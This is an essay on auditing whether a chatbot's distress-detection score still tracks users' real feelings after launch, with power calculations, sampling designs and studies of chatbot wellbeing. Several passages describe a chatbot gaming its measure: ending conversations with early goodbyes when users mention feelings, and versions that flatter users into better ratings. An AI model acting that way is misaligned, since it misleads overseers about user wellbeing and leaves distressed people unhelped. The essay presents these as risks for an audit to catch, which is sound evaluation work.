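Such a trial would not be hard for a large company to run. If Meta had asked one question about how they felt to about 1,000 users of each version, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation. To measure the effect of the early goodbyes on unhappy users as precisely, it would have needed about 1,000 unhappy users of each version, and so would have had to ask many more people.

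## Checking whether the score still tracks feeling once it is in use

Testing a detector before launch shows how well its score tracked feeling at that time. That result can go out of date when the chatbot, the detector or the way people write changes, and the company can't tell from the score alone. To check, it has to collect self-reports that the system can't access, retest the detector against them after each change, interview people the detector didn't flag, follow up with people who stopped using the chatbot, and assign new versions to users at random.

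### Self-reports the system never sees

The company collects users' ratings outside the chat, as it would before launch, and keeps them out of the chatbot's training data and away from the detector. It is safest if the team that builds the chatbot has no access to them.

Participants shouldn't see their detector scores either. *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025) tested a dashboard that showed people the emotions a program detected in their messages. Over half liked it, but some disagreed with its results, including one person who had felt more anger than sadness. The program also detected more negative and less positive emotion in the messages of people who used the dashboard, and some of them may have been trying to convey their emotions more clearly. In an audit, a change like that would affect the score the company is trying to test.

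One question each evening is often enough to measure a person's average feelings. In *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments*, Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020) had 90 Americans aged 50 or over rate their emotions six times a day for a week, and again every evening. People's averages from the two methods correlated at 0.95 or higher. The correlation was as low as 0.51 for instability, meaning how much a person's feelings change from one rating to the next. A company that claims to track changes in people's feelings therefore needs several ratings a day from at least some of them.

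### Repeating the agreement test

The company then correlates scores with self-reports before and after each change. To detect a fall from one correlation to another, it needs this many people in each wave:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (z₁ − z₂)² + 3

Here z is Fisher's transformation of each correlation r, ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)). The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Correlations of 0.50 and 0.35 give z values of 0.549 and 0.365, so the company needs about 467 people per wave.

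Detecting a fall in the correlation from 0.50 to 0.45 would take about 3,760 people per wave, so a company with 467 would usually miss it. Ten updates that each lowered the correlation by 0.015 could all go unnoticed, yet together they would bring it down to 0.35. Comparing every wave with the original one as well as the previous one helps catch this. Twelve independent tests a year would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing had changed, so the company should repeat the test before acting on a surprising result.

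The 467 ratings have to come from 467 different people. Suppose the company instead collects ten ratings from each of about 47 people, and half of the variation in the ratings comes from lasting differences between people. Those ratings would estimate average distress only about as precisely as 85 independent ratings. Han and colleagues treated each prompt in Meta's trial as independent when they calculated how certain their results were. If many prompts came from the same users, the results were less certain than they calculated.

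The correlation can also fall because the chatbot is helping the most distressed users, which makes distress vary less across users. With the same slope and noise, the correlation would drop from 0.50 to 0.35 if the spread of distress shrank by about a third. It would drop by the same amount if the spread stayed the same and the slope fell by about a third, which would mean the score had become less responsive to distress. The company should therefore report the slope and the spread of the self-reports next to each correlation.

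### Interviewing people the alarm didn't flag

A review of alarms would miss the bereaved student who wrote "I'm fine, just tired." The company has to interview a random sample of unflagged users to find people like her.

The example of 10,000 people from the previous section shows why the score needs checking once it is in use. The alarm rate fell by about a fifth whether the chatbot helped 300 distressed people, taught them to hide their distress or drove them away.

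| What happened to the 300 | Share of alarms that are right | Distressed share of people not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 4.1% |
| The chatbot helped them | 44% | 3.7% |
| They learned to hide it | 49% | 6.3% |
| They left | 45% | 3.8% |

Reviewing the alarms would be misleading, because the share that are correct falls most when the chatbot works as intended. Distress among unflagged users rises only if users have learned to hide it. Detecting the rise from 4.1% to 6.3% takes about 1,580 interviews per wave at the same power and significance level as before, or over 500 hours at 20 minutes each.

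A smaller sample can give an earlier warning. The company could interview only people whom the alarm flagged in one period but not the next. If each person's chance of setting off the alarm is independent from one period to the next, 23% of these people would be distressed before the change and 42% after the 300 learned to hide. About 85 interviews per wave would detect that rise. In practice, the same people tend to set off an alarm repeatedly, so the true numbers would differ. This sample also leaves out anyone who has hidden their distress from the start, so it can't replace the random sample.

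People who hide their distress from a chatbot may also hide it from an interviewer. If half of them did, the interviews would show a rise from 3.0% to 3.9%, and detecting that rise would take about 6,200 people per wave. A promise of confidentiality would probably lead more of them to tell the interviewer.

### Following up people who left

The table can't show whether the company helped the 300 or lost them, because their distress no longer appears in its data in either case. The company has to ask users when they sign up whether it may contact them after they stop using the chatbot. It can then ask the same questions of a sample of users who left and a sample who stayed.

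Suppose the 300 leave along with 700 others, of whom 70 are distressed. Then 37% of those who leave are distressed, compared with 7% of those who stay. About 30 people from each group would be enough to detect a gap that large. But distressed people may be more likely to abandon any app, so the company also needs to know how large the gap was before the change.

The timing of the check also matters, because someone who has just left a chatbot may be sad about leaving it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that people felt sadder about their conversations ending as a four-week study went on, particularly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Asking people again a month later would help separate this sadness from distress they already had.

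### Assigning new versions at random

A comparison of users before and after a change can't show that the change caused the difference. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks with ChatGPT. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season. People who started out very lonely also tended to report less loneliness at the end, which may only have been a return towards their usual level. A company that checks on the people it flagged last week will likewise find that many feel better, whatever the chatbot did.

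Random assignment deals with both problems if the company counts everyone, including those who leave, under the version they started with. As in the Meta example, about 1,000 people per version would be enough to detect a small difference in felt distress.

The company can then compare the change in the score with the change in self-reported distress. Suppose a new version lowers the average score by 5 points. The detector from the first section adds 5 points for each point of distress, so distress should have fallen by 1 point. If self-reported distress fell by only 0.2 points, that accounts for 1 point of the drop in the score, and the other 4 came from something else, such as topic or wording.

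In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a gap between the sentiment of students' messages and the mood students reported. They randomly assigned 45 university students to one of three ways of practising mindfulness for 30 days, two of which included a chatbot. One was a general chatbot, and the other also coached students through exercises from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage strong emotions. The sentiment of students' messages, scored from 0 to 10 by a classifier, rose by 4.28 points with the coaching chatbot and by 1.59 with the general one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). Students also picked one of five emojis to show their mood before and after practising, and the change in mood did not differ significantly between the groups.

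The coaching chatbot may have drawn more positive wording from students because its exercises called for it. But only 42 students finished, or about 14 per group. A study that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in mood only if the difference is about one standard deviation, which is very large. The coaching may therefore have improved mood by a modest amount that the study missed. Ye and colleagues describe the sentiment score as a measure of language, not emotional state, but the coaching chatbot would have looked like a clear success on that score alone.

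In Fang and colleagues' trial, the scores agreed with self-reports in one comparison but not in another. The researchers used a language model to look for emotional content, such as sharing problems or seeking support, in 981 people's conversations with a chatbot. People assigned to text chat showed more of it than people assigned to voice chat, and they ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, after adjusting for time spent. People told to discuss personal topics also produced more emotional content, because their instructions asked for it. They ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent.

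Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, found better agreement between sentiment and reported happiness. A group of 334 people had three short conversations with a GPT-4 chatbot about topics such as gratitude or a time they felt depressed, and 193 others wrote brief journal entries on the same topics. Everyone rated their happiness after each conversation or entry. On negative topics, the sentiment of people's messages rose during the chat, and they reported more happiness afterwards than the journal writers did. A model fitted to the chats also predicted the journal writers' average happiness from the sentiment of their entries, with a correlation of 0.47.

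Heffner and colleagues recruited the two groups separately, and the chatbot group was nearly eight years older on average, so the chatbot may not explain all of the difference in happiness. The topics also asked people to write about their feelings, which makes those feelings easier to detect. *A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation* (2025) also reports that both self-rated mood and sentiment rose after sessions with a robot, but two averages can rise together even if the people whose words became most cheerful aren't the ones who felt better.

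Kirk and colleagues' trial shows that the timing of self-reports can change the result, although it didn't score users' text. They assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to very warm, for a short conversation every weekday. People felt about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale after talking to the warmer versions than after the colder ones. After a month, the two groups did not differ on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, and the trial was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. An audit based only on self-reports taken right after each conversation would have missed that the benefit didn't last.

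People found the warmer versions more engaging, but this advantage also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. A company that audits only in the week after a launch could be measuring the effect of novelty.

### Warning signs between audits

Audits take time, so it is useful to watch for signs that one is due. All of them can have harmless causes.

| Sign | Worrying explanation | Harmless explanation |
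|---|---|---|
| The score falls but self-reports stay flat | The score no longer tracks feeling | Too few self-reports to show a small improvement |
| Conversations get shorter, especially after a user mentions a feeling | The chatbot is closing them | Users get what they need sooner |
| Users' wording becomes less varied | They have learned which phrases are safe | More of them use the chatbot for one routine task |
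| Users' tone follows the chatbot's more closely | They are echoing its cheerfulness | It has cheered them up |
| The chatbot says goodbye more and asks fewer questions | It has learned to end conversations | Users prefer brief replies |
| People who used to score high stop answering surveys | They have given up on the service | They feel better and have lost interest |

Shorter conversations are the most ambiguous sign. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, though the extra time may not have caused this. A drop in length matters if it happens specifically when users bring up something painful.

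The company should compare how varied users' wording is in samples of equal length, such as 1,000 words from each month's messages. Longer texts repeat more words, so the share of distinct words rises when messages get shorter, even if people's vocabulary hasn't changed.

It also matters which measure of the chatbot's behaviour the company watches. In Meta's trial, average reply length changed by 2% or less, so an alert based on length would have missed the extra goodbyes.

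Echoing is harder to judge. When Heffner and colleagues' participants discussed negative topics, the chatbot's previous message influenced the tone of their next message more than their own previous message did. It accounted for 68.6% of the variation that the two together explained, compared with 46.1% for positive topics. These participants also reported being happier than the journal writers, so some of the change in tone may have been genuine. A sentiment score can't distinguish a user who has cheered up from one who is matching the chatbot's tone, so the company has to ask users how they feel.

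### When distressed people don't answer

A survey can miss the same people the detector misses. Suppose 10% of users are distressed, and 15% of them answer the survey, compared with 30% of other users. About 5.3% of the answers will then come from distressed people. If a new version discourages distressed users and their response rate drops to 10%, that share falls to about 3.6%. The survey would show an improvement although nobody feels better, and the detector's falling score would seem to confirm it.

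Non-response can be large. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, describe a trial, reported in full by Fang and colleagues, that recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 (39%) completed it. Phang and colleagues also surveyed ordinary ChatGPT users through a pop-up and received 4,076 answers. They warn that people chose whether to answer, and that the pop-up appeared only on the website, although the voice feature they were studying was at first available only on phones.

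One study of ChatGPT users could compare survey answers with the classifier's results for only about 400 people. The classifier found more emotional conversations among those who considered ChatGPT a friend. This checks the classifier against self-report, but the survey mostly asked how people saw ChatGPT, so it gives little information about distress.

Weighting the answers so that respondents match all users on age or past scores helps only if people who didn't answer feel the same as respondents who resemble them. People who have learned to hide their distress have low scores, so weighting by score would treat them as calm. It is better to pick a small random sample of people who didn't answer and try hard to get their answers, by paying them or letting them answer by phone.

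### When self-reports become targets

Once a company knows how each version of its chatbot affects self-reports, it will want to choose the version with the best results. Doing so selects for better self-reports, even if they are never used in training. Suppose the company tests 20 versions on 1,000 people each, and all the versions affect people equally. The version with the best results will still look about 0.06 standard deviations better than average by luck. Testing that version again on new people would remove this bias.

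Choosing by self-report can also favour versions that change how people answer. A chatbot that keeps telling users how much progress they have made might lead them to give better ratings without feeling much better. The company can reduce this risk by varying the questions and the time of day it asks them, and by keeping one measure, such as the interviews, that it never uses to choose between versions.

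Behaviour can provide a partial check. At the end of their study, Kirk and colleagues let participants choose whether to spend time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Those who did had reported more sadness about the conversations ending (65.6 against 35.9 on a 100-point scale), which suggests the self-reports measured something real. But people also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest version, and 15.8% of them felt worse afterwards. Behaviour has several possible causes too, so it can support self-reports but not replace them.

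### Asking people in distress

An audit most needs data from people in severe distress, who are also the people it could most easily harm. Ye and colleagues excluded anyone with moderately severe depression or any sign of suicidal thoughts, and gave them information about where to get help. This was a reasonable precaution in a small study of an unproven tool, but the results don't show how the score performs for people in severe distress.

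An audit that includes people who were not flagged needs staff who can respond to distress. If the company interviews 1,580 of them, it should expect to find about 65 who are distressed, or about 100 if users have learned to hide it. The company has to decide beforehand what interviewers will do if someone is in danger, and tell participants this before they answer, even if some then answer less candidly.

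Consent is harder to handle when users are randomly assigned. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, and they ran theirs with paid volunteers on separate accounts. Volunteers chatting for five minutes a day may not behave like people who turn to a chatbot because they can't sleep.

There is a fair case for randomly staggering a release that a company has already decided on, since companies change their chatbots all the time without asking, and a random rollout exposes users to no more risk than releasing the same version to everyone. This doesn't justify releasing a version that the company suspects will make people feel worse in order to measure the harm, or questioning users about their feelings without permission. Some people hide their distress because they don't want anyone to find it, and they should be able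 to refuse an interview without losing access to the chatbot.
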